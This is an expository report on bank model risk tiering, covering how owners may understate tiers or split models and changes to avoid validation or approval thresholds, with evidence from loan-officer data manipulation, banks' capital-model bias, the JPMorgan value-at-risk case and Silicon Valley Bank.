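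A spreadsheet might calculate a loss reserve by multiplying each loan balance by a fixed loss rate. The multiplication is simple arithmetic, but someone had to estimate the rates, probably by applying statistics to past defaults. An owner who describes only the multiplication can make the whole calculation look exempt. This omission can be innocent, because the people who run the spreadsheet may have inherited the rates without knowing where they came from. Loss rates typed into the spreadsheet with no source are a sign of it.

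The definition does not include materiality, so a simple tool can fall outside it however much money depends on the result. This is a weakness because simple tools can do serious harm. Kiritz and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence of firms that did not rigorously validate simple but highly risky models and then suffered severe regulatory problems and reputational damage.

Many removals will be correct. Dropping a simple tool follows a bank's own rules if the bank has adopted the new definition, but breaks them if its policy still uses the 2011 wording. KPMG, which sells help with such reviews, says the new definition allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping", but it also tells banks to confirm which other controls will cover the tools they drop. A large clean-up could make it easier for an owner to remove a tool that belongs in the inventory, because reviewers have less time for each claim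 when hundreds arrive together.

Under the new guidance, an immaterial model needs so little work that its owner saves little by arguing that it isn't a model. Owners of tools that would otherwise be in Tier 1 still have a strong incentive to argue this, and wrongly excluding those tools does the most damage.

The change matters for anti-money-laundering systems, many of which flag payments by fixed rules. The new definition would partly support the overloaded validators' decision to exclude all nonstatistical models. The OCC has also withdrawn a 2021 statement on how model risk principles apply to these systems. In the sample scorecard, anti-money-laundering use adds 30 points to a model's score, but a tool that the bank no longer counts as a model is not scored.

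### The wider UK definition

The same arguments are less useful to an owner in the UK. The Prudential Regulation Authority's definition of a model does not require complexity, and it covers methods based on mathematical theory as well as statistics, economics and finance. An owner also cannot exclude a tool merely because its inputs are managers' judgements or its result is "high", "medium" or "low".

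The UK principles also partly cover rule-based methods that fall outside the definition of a model. If such a method is complex and has a material effect on business decisions, the bank should consider applying the relevant parts of its model risk framework. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects sound, clearly documented controls for simpler rule-based methods too. An owner who successfully argues that a method is not a model may therefore still have to do much of the work that a model would require.

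A bank that operates in both the UK and the US could use the UK definition everywhere. This would be simpler, but it would keep more tools in the US inventory than the US agencies ask for. If the bank uses both definitions, the same spreadsheet may need a tier in the UK but not in the US. Because the two inventories would then differ for legitimate reasons, it would be harder to notice a US owner who had applied the exemption too broadly.

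### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The US guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, regardless of how complex they are or how much depends on them. If a bank replaces a Tier 1 credit model with a language model that reads applications and recommends decisions, the new tool is outside the guidance even though the same lending is at stake. An owner who wants less validation can now argue that a tool is either too simple or too novel to be covered.

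How much the owner gains from this argument depends on what the bank requires of AI instead. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that a bank's wider risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. If those controls are light, the owner gains almost as much as from any other "not a model" claim. If the bank treats AI more strictly than ordinary models, the owner will prefer to describe the tool as traditional statistics. Tools that combine the two can be described either way, such as a conventional default model that takes a language model's summary of the borrower's accounts as an input.

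Supervisors still pay attention to the excluded tools. In May 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the bank regulator expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing a Reuters story, reported that by June examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. In September, Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

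In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" after an executive order. The framework suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much authority the bank gives the system, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The agent's simplicity might keep it out of the model inventory, but it would not justify a low rating under this framework.

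Under this approach, an owner gains less by understating complexity and more by overstating human oversight. The framework distinguishes a person who approves each output before the bank uses it from one who monitors the system and can step in. In the second case, the person needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An owner could name a reviewer who has the authority but receives thousands of outputs a day. The time the reviewer spends on each output would show whether the oversight is real.

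The framework also lists reversibility, the sensitivity of the data and the range of the system's permissions as possible factors in a rating. Permissions are harder to understate than complexity, because the bank's access controls record what an agent can do. But the framework sets no enforceable standards for banks, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a bank can still choose a classification that uses none of these factors.

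## When does splitting a model or a model change lower its tier?

An owner can answer every question on the tiering questionnaire truthfully and still get too low a tier, by dividing the model first. Suppose a bank puts every model with at least $1 billion of exposure in Tier 1, and one of its models estimates losses on $2.4 billion of small-business loans. The owner replaces it with three regional models that cover $0.8 billion each. None of them reaches Tier 1, although together they cover the same loans and share the same code, the same data and any mistakes in either. (All the figures in this case are invented.)

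Splitting a model reduces risk only to the extent that the parts can go wrong separately, because only unrelated errors partly cancel. Suppose the typical error in each regional model is 1% of its loans, or $8 million. If the three models are copies, they all err in the same direction, and the typical total error is $24 million, the same as before the split. If three teams had built them from different data and their errors were unrelated, the typical total would be $8 million × √3, or about $14 million.

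The number of validation days the owner saves depends on which tier the three regional models are placed in, because each needs its own validations. In the earlier invented example, a Tier 1 model took 300 working days of validation over ten years and a Tier 3 model took 20. If the regional models are placed in Tier 3, they take 60 days in total, and the split saves 240. If they are placed in Tier 2 and each needs three validations of 30 days, they take 270 days, and the split saves only 30.

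Splitting is most effective at lowering a model's tier where exposure alone decides the tier. It does not change how the bank uses the output, so if the original model fed the loss reserve, all three regional models do too. In the decision tree that Kiritz and colleagues reproduce, the split could lower the tier from high to moderate but no further.

To escape a high score for purpose, an owner would have to divide the calculation instead of the loans. One model could estimate each borrower's chance of default, and a second could turn those estimates into the loss reserve. The owner of the first model can then say that the model produces no regulatory figure and only supplies another model. A bank can prevent this by giving each model a tier at least as high as that of any model that depends heavily on it, but the bank then has to decide how much dependence counts as heavy.

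### Good reasons for separate models

A bank may need three regional models instead of one. Small businesses may be mostly farms in one region and mostly restaurants in another, and a single model fitted to both may not predict well for either. Debt recovery laws may also differ between regions, or one region's records may go back 20 years and another's only five. Separate models also let the bank correct one without changing the others.

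The files usually contain evidence of why a model or model change was split. The tests below are based on whether the parts can go wrong separately, and are not a supervisor's official list.

| Evidence | Points to one model | Points to separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Same code and equations | Different equations, or different inputs that matter |
| Data | One pooled data set sets all the coefficients | The developers fitted each model to its own region's records |
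| Developer | One team makes every change | Separate teams can change their own models |
| Timing | The split came just before tiering, or just after exposure passed $1 billion | The split came with a new business or a documented failure of the old model |
| Corrections | A bug in one requires the same fix in all | A bug in one rarely affects the others |

A shared developer is weak evidence that several models are really one, since one small team may build all of a bank's credit models. Shared coefficients are much stronger evidence, because three models with the same coefficients give the same result for the same borrower. The timing of a split is better evidence of intent than of risk. Three copies carry the same risk even if the owner made them years ago for an innocent reason, so a suspicious date should prompt a closer look but should not decide the tier.

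If validators can copy most of the first regional validation into the second and third, the bank has probably registered one model as three.

### Tiering the family as one

The natural remedy is to tier related models as a family. The bank adds up the exposure of all models that share a core, scores the family on its riskiest use, and gives every member the resulting tier. The three regional models then have a joint exposure of $2.4 billion and go into Tier 1. Validators can examine the shared code once and check separately how well it fits each region.

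This also removes the saving. If the shared validation takes 60 days and each of the three regional checks takes 10, a full round takes 90 days. Five rounds over ten years take 450 days, compared with 300 for the single model, so an owner with no other reason to split the model would not do so.

The hard part is deciding which models belong to the same family. If sharing a data source is enough, most of a bank's credit models could end up in one Tier 1 family, but if only identical code counts, a developer can avoid the grouping by changing a few lines. The test about corrections is probably the most useful, because it depends directly on whether the models share errors. A model inventory that lists shared components would let the second line apply this test without relying on each owner to mention the other models.

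The same problem arises with changes to a model. Suppose a bank requires a new validation when a change moves a model's output by more than 10%, and a developer makes four successive changes that each raise it by 3%. None needs validation, but together they raise the output by 12.6%. The bank can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one that validators approved, instead of with the previous version. Changes made in good faith will eventually exceed the threshold too, but requiring validation then seems right because the model differs considerably from the one validators checked.

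### The EU's ban on splitting a change

The clearest legal treatment of splitting concerns the models that EU banks use to calculate their capital requirements for credit risk. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to use such a model and to make any material change to it, but only has to notify the supervisor of other changes. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets out which changes are material. It doesn't deal with risk tiers, but a bank that gets a change into a lower category benefits much as a model owner does from a lower tier, because the change is checked less and can be used sooner.

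Article 3 forbids banks from splitting one material change into several less material ones. It also requires them, when in doubt, to choose the category of "highest potential materiality". A bank could copy this latter rule into its tiering policy, so that an owner who can't show that three models are separate has to treat them as one. But the rule depends on someone admitting doubt, and the bank makes the first classification itself.

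The regulation lists types of change that need permission however small their effect. It sorts other changes by size, using thresholds that apply only to decreases in the bank's risk-weighted exposure. This is a total in which riskier loans count for more, and the capital requirement is a percentage of it.

| Effect of the change on risk-weighted exposure for credit risk | What the bank must do |
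|---|---|
| Lowers the whole group's total by 1.5% or more | Get permission |
| Lowers the total covered by the rating system by 15% or more | Get permission |
| Lowers the rating system's total by 5% or more, but stays below both limits above | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
| Has a smaller effect, or none | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

A rating system is the set of methods, data, controls and software with which a bank rates one type of borrower. The 15% limit catches a large change to a small system, even if the change might barely affect the group. The two limits coincide for a system that accounts for a tenth of the group's total, because 15% of a tenth is 1.5%. The group limit is stricter for larger systems, and the 15% limit is stricter for smaller ones.

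The 2014 text does not explain when several modifications amount to one change. A bank that changes its treatment of property collateral in March and of vehicle collateral in June could count this as one change or two, which may determine whether it needs permission.

### Which changes count as one

In March 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, proposed limits on how banks can split model changes. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would make a bank add together modifications of the same nature to the same rating system, as well as modifications of different kinds made to one system simultaneously. For example, the EBA would count a new method for recoveries from collateral as a single change even if a bank applies it first to some types of collateral and later to others. The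 aim is to stop banks from staying below the thresholds by measuring pieces of a change separately, although the EBA does not say how often banks have tried this.

Under the EBA's draft, when one change affects several rating systems, the bank measures the effect on each system separately. The EBA considered using the combined effect, but chose separate measurement mainly because it could reduce the burden and complexity for banks, since a change may be material for one system but not for another.

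Two hypothetical cases show why this distinction matters. Each bank has a group total of €200 billion, so the 1.5% limit is €3 billion, and neither makes a type of change that always needs permission.

| | Three similar changes to one system | One change to three systems |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each rating system | €40 billion | €25 billion |
| Each cut, as a share of the group's total | €1.2 billion (0.6%) | €2 billion (1.0%) |
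| Figure to compare with the 1.5% limit | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Figure to compare with the 15% limit | 9% | 8% |
| Total cut | €3.6 billion | €6 billion |
| What the bank must do | Get permission | Give two months' notice |

If the first bank could count its three changes separately, each would lower the system's total by only 3%, and the bank could report them all afterwards. Because it has to add them together, it needs permission. The second bank cuts its total by much more without needing permission. With a capital requirement of 8%, it frees €480 million of capital, compared with €288 million at the first bank.

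The gap can grow with the number of systems. If a group's total comes entirely from twelve rating systems of equal size, a change that lowers each system's total by 14% also lowers the group's total by 14%. But when each system is assessed separately, the change breaches neither limit, because it lowers that system's total by 14% and the group's by less than 1.2%. In practice, a change with such a large effect might well be a redesign of a type that always needs permission. The bank would also have to give two months' notice, during which the supervisor can reclassify the change as material.

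A bank can't easily exploit this by dividing a rating system in three, because each new rating system needs its own approval, as the EBA notes. But an owner may be able to create the three regional models without asking anyone outside the business.

### Offsets, gaps and phased changes

Adding changes together can also help a bank avoid a threshold. Suppose one change cuts the group's total by 1.8% and another, to the same system on the same day, raises it by 0.5%. The draft appears to count them as one change with a net effect of 1.3%, which is below the limit. The bank would have to give the supervisor a breakdown of the effects, so the supervisor would see the offset. The EBA refused a related request from some banks, which wanted to set an increase from using one model for more loans against a decrease from using another for fewer. It said no because the two effects could offset each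 other in ways that supervisors don't want.

Changes remain separate if they are made at different times and differ in nature. A bank could cut the total by 1.0% in March with a new treatment of collateral and by another 1.0% in September with a new estimate of default risk. The thresholds apply to the difference between the totals just before and just after each change, so they miss the combined cut. Comparing each version with the last one the supervisor approved would catch it.

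In the EBA's consultation, some respondents asked what "changes of the same nature" meant, and some wanted a limited period for adding changes together. Others objected that an improvement ready for one model should not have to wait for the rest. The draft gives no precise definition and sets no general time limit, but it includes an exception for slow projects.

As an exception to the general rule against splitting, a bank that implements a change over more than a year may split modifications of the same nature into phases if this makes implementation more effective and efficient. It has to notify the supervisor of its plan, and may then compare each phase with the thresholds separately. The first bank's three cuts of 0.6% would need no permission if they were phases of an 18-month plan that met these conditions.

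The exception makes sense for a large group that can't replace software everywhere at once. But it gives a bank with an 11-month project a reason to make it last 13 months. The supervisor will see from the plan how the phases fit together, but may find it hard to tell whether the extra two months are necessary.

### Why fewer changes will need permission

The bundling rules are part of a reform that will let banks make many more model changes without permission. The EBA concluded that the existing rules classify too many changes as material. Reviewing applications had left supervisors less time to investigate problems they had found themselves, and banks had waited to correct known faults in their models. Respondents said approval had sometimes taken several years.

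The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025. More than 90% of them followed a bank's request for approval of a new model or of a material change to an existing one (ECB, 2026).

The EBA's main remedy is to shorten the list of changes that need permission whatever their size. The list would still include switching from a simple equation to a neural network, or from a bank's own default records to outside ratings. Most routine changes, such as adding a new risk factor, would need permission only if they breached a threshold or fundamentally altered how the model ranks borrowers.

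The EBA rejected a more radical version that relied on the thresholds alone. It estimated that this would have removed about 70% of the material changes of the previous three years, which it considered too many. It also rejected lower thresholds, because they would mostly have caught changes that didn't deserve a closer look. A third proposal would have required a change to be both large and of a listed type to count as material. The EBA objected that supervisors should generally review large falls in risk-weighted exposure, whatever their cause.

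The 70% figure suggests that most material changes were material because of their type, not their size. Splitting such a change would often have been pointless, since each piece might still be of a listed type. With a shorter list, the category will depend more often on size, which is easier to reduce by splitting. Clear bundling rules therefore matter more after the reform.

Banks will also set some of the limits themselves. A change is material if it alters the ranking of borrowers "in a fundamental manner", but each bank decides how to measure this and what threshold to apply. Each bank also decides when a new definition of default reclassifies enough loans to be significant. Respondents asked for a common threshold for the definition of default, but the EBA declined because banks' models and portfolios vary too much. A bank that sets these limits too high can avoid classifying a change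 as material without splitting it. As a partial check, the draft requires an independent review within the bank of how it classified each change.

### What a bank still gains by splitting

A separate ECB reform reduces the delay that a material label causes. From 1 October 2026, a bank can use a materially changed credit model shortly after it submits a complete application, if its internal control function credibly confirms that the model meets the rules and that the bank is ready. The ECB can still make the bank wait for an on-site investigation in sensitive cases.

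If the new model lowers risk weights, a floor keeps them at or above 98% of their previous level until the ECB has investigated on site. The invented bank with three similar changes wanted to cut a €40 billion total by €3.6 billion, or 9%. If it declares them as one material change, the floor limits the cut to about €0.8 billion at first. If it could pass them off as three minor changes, it would get the whole €3.6 billion without permission. With a capital requirement of 8%, splitting the change would lower the capital the bank needs by about €224 million until the ECB lifts the floor. A bank whose change raises its risk weights or leaves them the same now has much less reason to split it.

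The EBA's draft may take longer to come into force. The EBA sent it to the European Commission on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). In June, a status page for the EBA's *Regulatory Technical Standards on the conditions for assessing the materiality of extensions* still listed the draft as "not yet applicable", and the Commission does not appear to have adopted it since. A similar standard for market risk models took just over a year, from the final draft in June 2024 (EBA, 2024) to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) in July 2025. At the same pace, the Commission would adopt the credit risk standard in about April 2027. Until the new standard takes effect, banks have to follow the older text.

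## What evidence is there that bank staff do this?

There is little public evidence that model owners understate tiers, and it consists mostly of warnings. The evidence of similar conduct in banks is much stronger. It includes cases of loan officers re-entering an applicant's data until the score passes, and of banks' own models understating the risk used to set their capital requirements. Those loan officers and banks gained money or freedom to take risks, whereas a model owner who understates a tier mainly avoids work and delay.

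### Direct evidence on tiers

The surveys by RMA, ProSight, PwC and Deloitte describe how banks use tiers and how often they validate models. They don't reliably measure how many owners describe their models wrongly, because the risk managers who answer the surveys know only about the errors their own staff have caught.

UK supervisors have criticised banks' handling of models in general, but these criticisms are not evidence of under-tiering, since a bank can have a bad model in the right tier. The Chartered IIA, the UK body for internal auditors, reports in *New model risk management rules inc. simpler regime firms* that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) found poor model risk management when it reviewed applications to use internal capital models and methods for estimating loan losses. The PRA's *Thematic feedback 2022/2023 written auditor reporting* warned that model risk "remains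 elevated" and urged banks to question whether their adjustments to loan-loss models were complete.

The most explicit warning comes from *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026) by the software vendor MathWorks, which advises banks to prepare for the "obvious criticism" that they moved models to lower tiers simply to reduce work. MathWorks is predicting what a sceptical reviewer will suspect, and it gives no example of a bank doing this.

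Saving work is also a legitimate purpose of tiering. Kiritz and colleagues say that one of them built a scorecard at Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, to streamline a massive validation effort while it was restating its accounts. The closest thing to abuse they report is the attempt by overloaded validators to exclude all nonstatistical models, and those validators were second-line staff, not model owners.

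Few cases would probably become public even if under-tiering were common, for two reasons. US examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential, and usually become public only through an enforcement order or a review of a failed bank. Under-tiering also has no obvious outcome for researchers to measure, because a model in too low a tier may work well for years. By contrast, a borrower whose income was exaggerated is more likely to default, and researchers can count defaults.

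### Loan officers who tried again

A credit score based on data that a salesperson enters closely parallels a tiering questionnaire. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered the applicant's income, debts and other facts, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It automatically rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off. The officer could not overrule a rejection but could change the data and request a new rating.

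Officers earned a fee for each loan they made, whether or not the borrower repaid, and their bonuses could reach 25% of their fixed salaries. On average, the fee was about 20 times the extra an officer earned when an acceptable loan was rated one notch better, so officers gained by far the most from a change that moved an application past the cut-off.

The bank later checked the documents for a random sample of loans. Its official systems kept only the last version of each application, but one rarely used risk system had stored every attempt. Loan officers generally didn't know this. That system held 442,255 attempts, an average of 1.83 per application.

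In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the economy, but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The extra attempts moved with the cut-off. Applications first rated 12, which used to pass and now failed, received 0.83 more attempts on average than before. Most of those rated 15 or worse, which were now further from passing, received fewer.

| | Cut-off at 14 (2008) | Cut-off at 11 (2009–10) |
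|---|---|---|
| Average attempts when the first rating just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average attempts when the first rating just failed | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Defaults within a year among loans accepted at the cut-off after one or two attempts | 7.09% | 7.83% |
| The same, after more than two attempts | 12.15% | 10.11% |

Extra attempts alone don't prove manipulation, because an officer whose application fails has a good reason to check for typing mistakes. Berg and colleagues tested that explanation by looking at defaults. If officers were only correcting errors, loans that took several attempts should default no more often than other loans with the same final rating, but at the cut-off they defaulted considerably more often.

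The gap was statistically significant only at the cut-off, and when the cut-off moved from rating 14 to rating 11, the gap moved with it. If the borrowers had really been different, for instance because people with complicated finances need more attempts and also default more, the gap should have appeared at every rating.

The details of the changes also point to manipulation. Loans defaulted more often when the attempts followed each other quickly, which left little time to check anything with the customer. They also defaulted more often when the officer had reduced the applicant's recorded debts or living costs. An officer can lower these figures by leaving something out, but needs a document to support a higher income.

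One officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan with existing debts of €23,000, and the system rejected it. The officer raised the monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, which the system rejected, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan. That sequence does not look like the correction of a typing mistake. Few cases are this clear, though. The default rates show that manipulation was common enough to affect the average, but they cannot be used to identify which officers did it.

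Officers mostly left applications unchanged when they had little to gain. Between the first attempt and the last, ratings improved by an average of 0.608 notches if the application had initially failed, but by only 0.023 if it had passed. If model owners behave similarly, most of the understatement should occur among models that would otherwise fall just inside a higher tier.

Officers also made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings relied more on records the officer couldn't edit, such as account activity. This suggests that tiering answers drawn from a bank's own systems are safer from manipulation than answers a model owner types in.

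The study can't show how strongly model owners respond to their own incentives. An officer handled about 43 applications over the period, got an immediate answer to each attempt and earned a fee for each success. A model owner may answer one questionnaire a year, and the second line often runs the tiering tool, so owners have less opportunity to experiment. Officers who had recently made few loans made more attempts, as did more experienced officers. An owner who has seen many models tiered may also have learned which answers lead to a lower tier, but the reward is a lighter validation and an earlier launch rather than a fee, and nobody has measured how far people will distort the facts for that.

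### Banks that understate risk to save capital

The loan officers gained at their bank's expense, because the bank bore the extra defaults. When a bank's own model sets its capital requirement, the bank itself gains from a low estimate of risk. Colliard's theory, described earlier, predicts that banks will then choose optimistic models, and more so when the gain is larger.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) tested this with records of individual loans in Germany, where some banks began to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements and others kept to the regulator's standard approach. The banks that used models systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain underreported it more. An earlier version of the paper found that the estimates banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates.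 If a hypothetical bank predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and the true rate is 2.5% to 3%, it has missed between a fifth and a third of the defaults.

Loans under the two approaches could differ in real risk, since a bank might apply its models first to its safest customers. The researchers therefore compared loans to the same firm in the same year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a Cato Institute summary of the study, says that banks still reported lower default probabilities for loans under the model-based approach, and that these estimates were further from actual defaults. A recession can't easily explain this, because it would hit the same firm whichever approach its lender used.

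Banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans their models rated as safer. This may be because the staff who set prices saw risks that the regulatory estimates left out. The interest rates are weaker evidence than the comparison of defaults, because they also depend on the loan's length, its collateral and the customer's bargaining power.

Honest error is harder to rule out. A bank building its first capital model may have only a few good years of data, and the model will then be too optimistic whatever the bank intends. But honest errors shouldn't be larger at banks with more to gain, so the study's best evidence of motive is that the errors were larger at those banks. Banks that adopted the models got lower capital charges and increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that didn't.

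*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares the risk estimates that US banks reported for syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower under a single agreement. Because the banks were assessing the same borrower, differences between their estimates can't come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low capital requirement, reported lower risk. The pattern was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, so they seem to have reflected less of what the banks knew.

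If poorly capitalised banks simply had worse modellers, their estimates should err in both directions, and the errors wouldn't obviously be worst on the loans where a low estimate saves the most capital.

In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found a similar pattern in trading. Banks measure trading risk by value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed only rarely. At a 99% confidence level, they should exceed it on about two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported value-at-risk substantially more often in the next quarter, which means the reported figure had been too low.

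Turbulent markets are an obvious rival explanation, because they reduce a bank's capital and also produce losses that an honestly built model, fitted to calmer years, fails to predict. Begley and colleagues therefore used the penalties in the international Basel rules. A bank calculates its capital requirement by multiplying its value-at-risk by at least three if it has up to four excess losses in a year, and the multiplier rises in steps to four at ten or more. The expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly at points in this schedule, while market conditions don't, and the results at those points supported the link between underreporting and saving capital.

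These studies show that the direction and size of errors can depend on what the bank gains from them, but not who caused the errors. A chief risk officer might have asked for a lower number, or dozens of modellers might each have picked the more convenient of two defensible methods.

These studies are also a poor test of tiering, because many banks put regulatory capital models in their top tier. If the models studied were in that tier, they were biased despite the heaviest checking, which is a reason not to expect too much from correct tiering. The studies don't show how much worse the bias would have been with lighter checks.

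### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

A single case can show details that averages can't, such as who asked for a change and when. JPMorgan's chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, and by early 2012 it held a very large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. A US Senate subcommittee published an account of what happened, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), and the bank published its own, *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013).

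In January 2012 the office's value-at-risk exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit for four days in a row. The bank raised the limit temporarily while it rushed through a new model for the office. At the end of the month the new model halved the office's value-at-risk, from $132 million to $66 million, although the positions were no safer. The portfolio later lost at least $6.2 billion.

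Part of the fall came from a mistake. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. One step was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, which gives 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The error made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

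Incentives could have contributed to that mistake even if nobody planned it. The modeller had reported to the trader who asked for the new model. The office pressed for quick approval, and the bank's task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work as a result and may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws. The people involved also believed that the old model overstated the risk, which was a respectable argument for replacing it.

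The evidence of intent is therefore mixed. The office plainly wanted a lower number and got one at a convenient moment, but it may also have sincerely believed that the old one was wrong. It would help to know whether the bank would have accepted a model that doubled the figure after equally little testing.

The office gained room under a limit. The bank did review the model, though in a rush, so the office did not use a low tier to avoid review. The case does show how a business line's hurry can weaken an independent group's work. An owner who wants a low tier before a launch can apply the same pressure.

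### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank, whose parent company held about $212 billion in assets, failed on March 10, 2023. It had invested a large inflow of deposits in long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve concluded in the *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review that the bank had changed its own assumptions "to reduce how these risks were measured" and had not fully addressed the risks themselves.

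The assumption concerned how long customers would leave their money in the bank. A deposit that pays little interest is worth more to a bank when market rates are high, provided that the customer doesn't withdraw it. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of securities that lose 5% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point, and $90 billion of deposits. If the bank assumes that the deposits will stay for about two years, the same rise in rates makes them worth roughly 2% more to it. If it assumes four years, the gain is roughly 4%. (All these figures are invented.)

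| Assumed life of the deposits | Loss on securities | Gain on deposits | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Four years | $5 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

If the bank's internal limit were $2 billion, it would breach the limit under the first assumption and comply under the second, even though its securities and customers would be the same.

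The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* found that Silicon Valley Bank had breached its long-term interest rate limits on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records another breach in the last quarter of 2021. In April 2022 the bank responded to that breach by adopting what the reviewers called "counterintuitive modeling assumptions" about its deposits. Over the same period it removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. Later that year, after repeatedly failing its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, it switched to less conservative assumptions for those tests too.

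Senior managers had a financial motive, because their pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and included no measure of risk. Hedging or selling long-term securities would have reduced profits, while changing an assumption cost the bank almost nothing.

Some evidence also points to honest error. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* reported that in April 2022 the bank hired a consultant, whose report judged the deposits to be safer than previously thought. Managers may have believed it. Removing the hedges fits honest error better than deliberate concealment, because managers who knew how exposed the bank was would have had reason to keep them, unless they cared only about the next few quarters' profits. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes a management team that concentrated on short-term measures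 and profitability without understanding the longer-term exposure.

The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and one director told supervisors that controls always lag growth. Rapid growth may also have contributed, but it doesn't explain why the assumption changed in the direction that removed the breach.

The timing is strong evidence that the limit prompted the change, but weaker evidence that anyone knew the new assumption was false. The consultant's report would make such knowledge hard to prove. The assumption turned out to be badly wrong when customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, but that doesn't show what managers believed eleven months earlier.

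A model owner who changes how a model's exposure is measured to keep it below a tier boundary would be doing something similar to what happened at Silicon Valley Bank. The people who benefited there, however, included the senior managers who should have challenged the change, whereas most under-tiering would benefit only one business line.

### Honest errors that all point the same way

A bias in the profitable direction can come from lying, from random error, or from people looking for mistakes only when they dislike the answer. Researchers often treat it as a sign of manipulation.

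Suppose a bank tiers 200 models and gets 20 of them wrong by accident, ten too high and ten too low. Owners notice the ten high ratings, because each means more work, and they dispute them with accurate facts. Nobody disputes the ten low ratings. After the disputes, the bank has ten wrong tiers, all of them too low, although no owner has made a false statement. (These figures are invented.)

The bank could distinguish this from deliberate understatement if it had kept the first answers. Accidental errors should make some of the first ratings too high and others too low, but if owners shade their answers from the start, those ratings will be too low on average. A bank that keeps only the final questionnaire can't make this comparison, just as the lender in Berg's study couldn't have made it from its official records.

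Honest but one-sided checking could explain some of the loan officers' results, but is unlikely to explain most of what they did. An officer who corrects only the mistakes that hurt an application leaves the helpful ones in place, so the loan will be riskier than its rating suggests even if every correction is true. However, true corrections should make the rating more accurate, so the change in rating should help to predict default. Berg and colleagues found that the first rating helped to predict default and the change did not. The quick revisions and the shrinking debts are further evidence against honest correction.

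One-sided checking fits the JPMorgan case much better than lying does. The bank's staff examined the old model when it produced an inconvenient breach, but a simple arithmetic error went uncorrected in the new model while its results were welcome. In tiering, one-sided checking may be more common than lying, because a model owner can do it without being dishonest or breaking any rule. Punishing false answers wouldn't stop it, so the second line would have to examine low ratings as closely as owners examine high ones.

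## Who decides a disputed tier?

A second line that examines low ratings closely will sometimes disagree with a model's owner, and someone must then decide the tier. According to Kiritz and colleagues, the owner usually supplies the facts and the head of model risk signs off the tier. Owners or users who disagree can challenge it and escalate the dispute, but Kiritz and colleagues don't say who hears these appeals. The surveys by KPMG, PwC and Deloitte give no figures on how often owners appeal or how often they win.

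### Overrides and attestations

The head of model risk can usually override the tiering tool when its result looks wrong. At some banks, the head may raise a tier but not lower it. Likewise, in the sample scorecard in Kiritz and colleagues, the head can use the 50 discretionary points only to raise a score. ProSight's *Model Risk Framework for Medium-Sized and Small Banks* (2025) suggests a weaker power that can also lower a score. Its scorecard has ten items worth up to 5 points each, and the discretionary adjustment can add or subtract 5 points.

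Only some banks make owners attest to the facts behind a tier. In KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2020), a survey of 48 banks, 65% had a regular process for attesting that inventory records were accurate and complete. The question covered the whole inventory, so the figure is only a rough guide to what owners attest about tiers.

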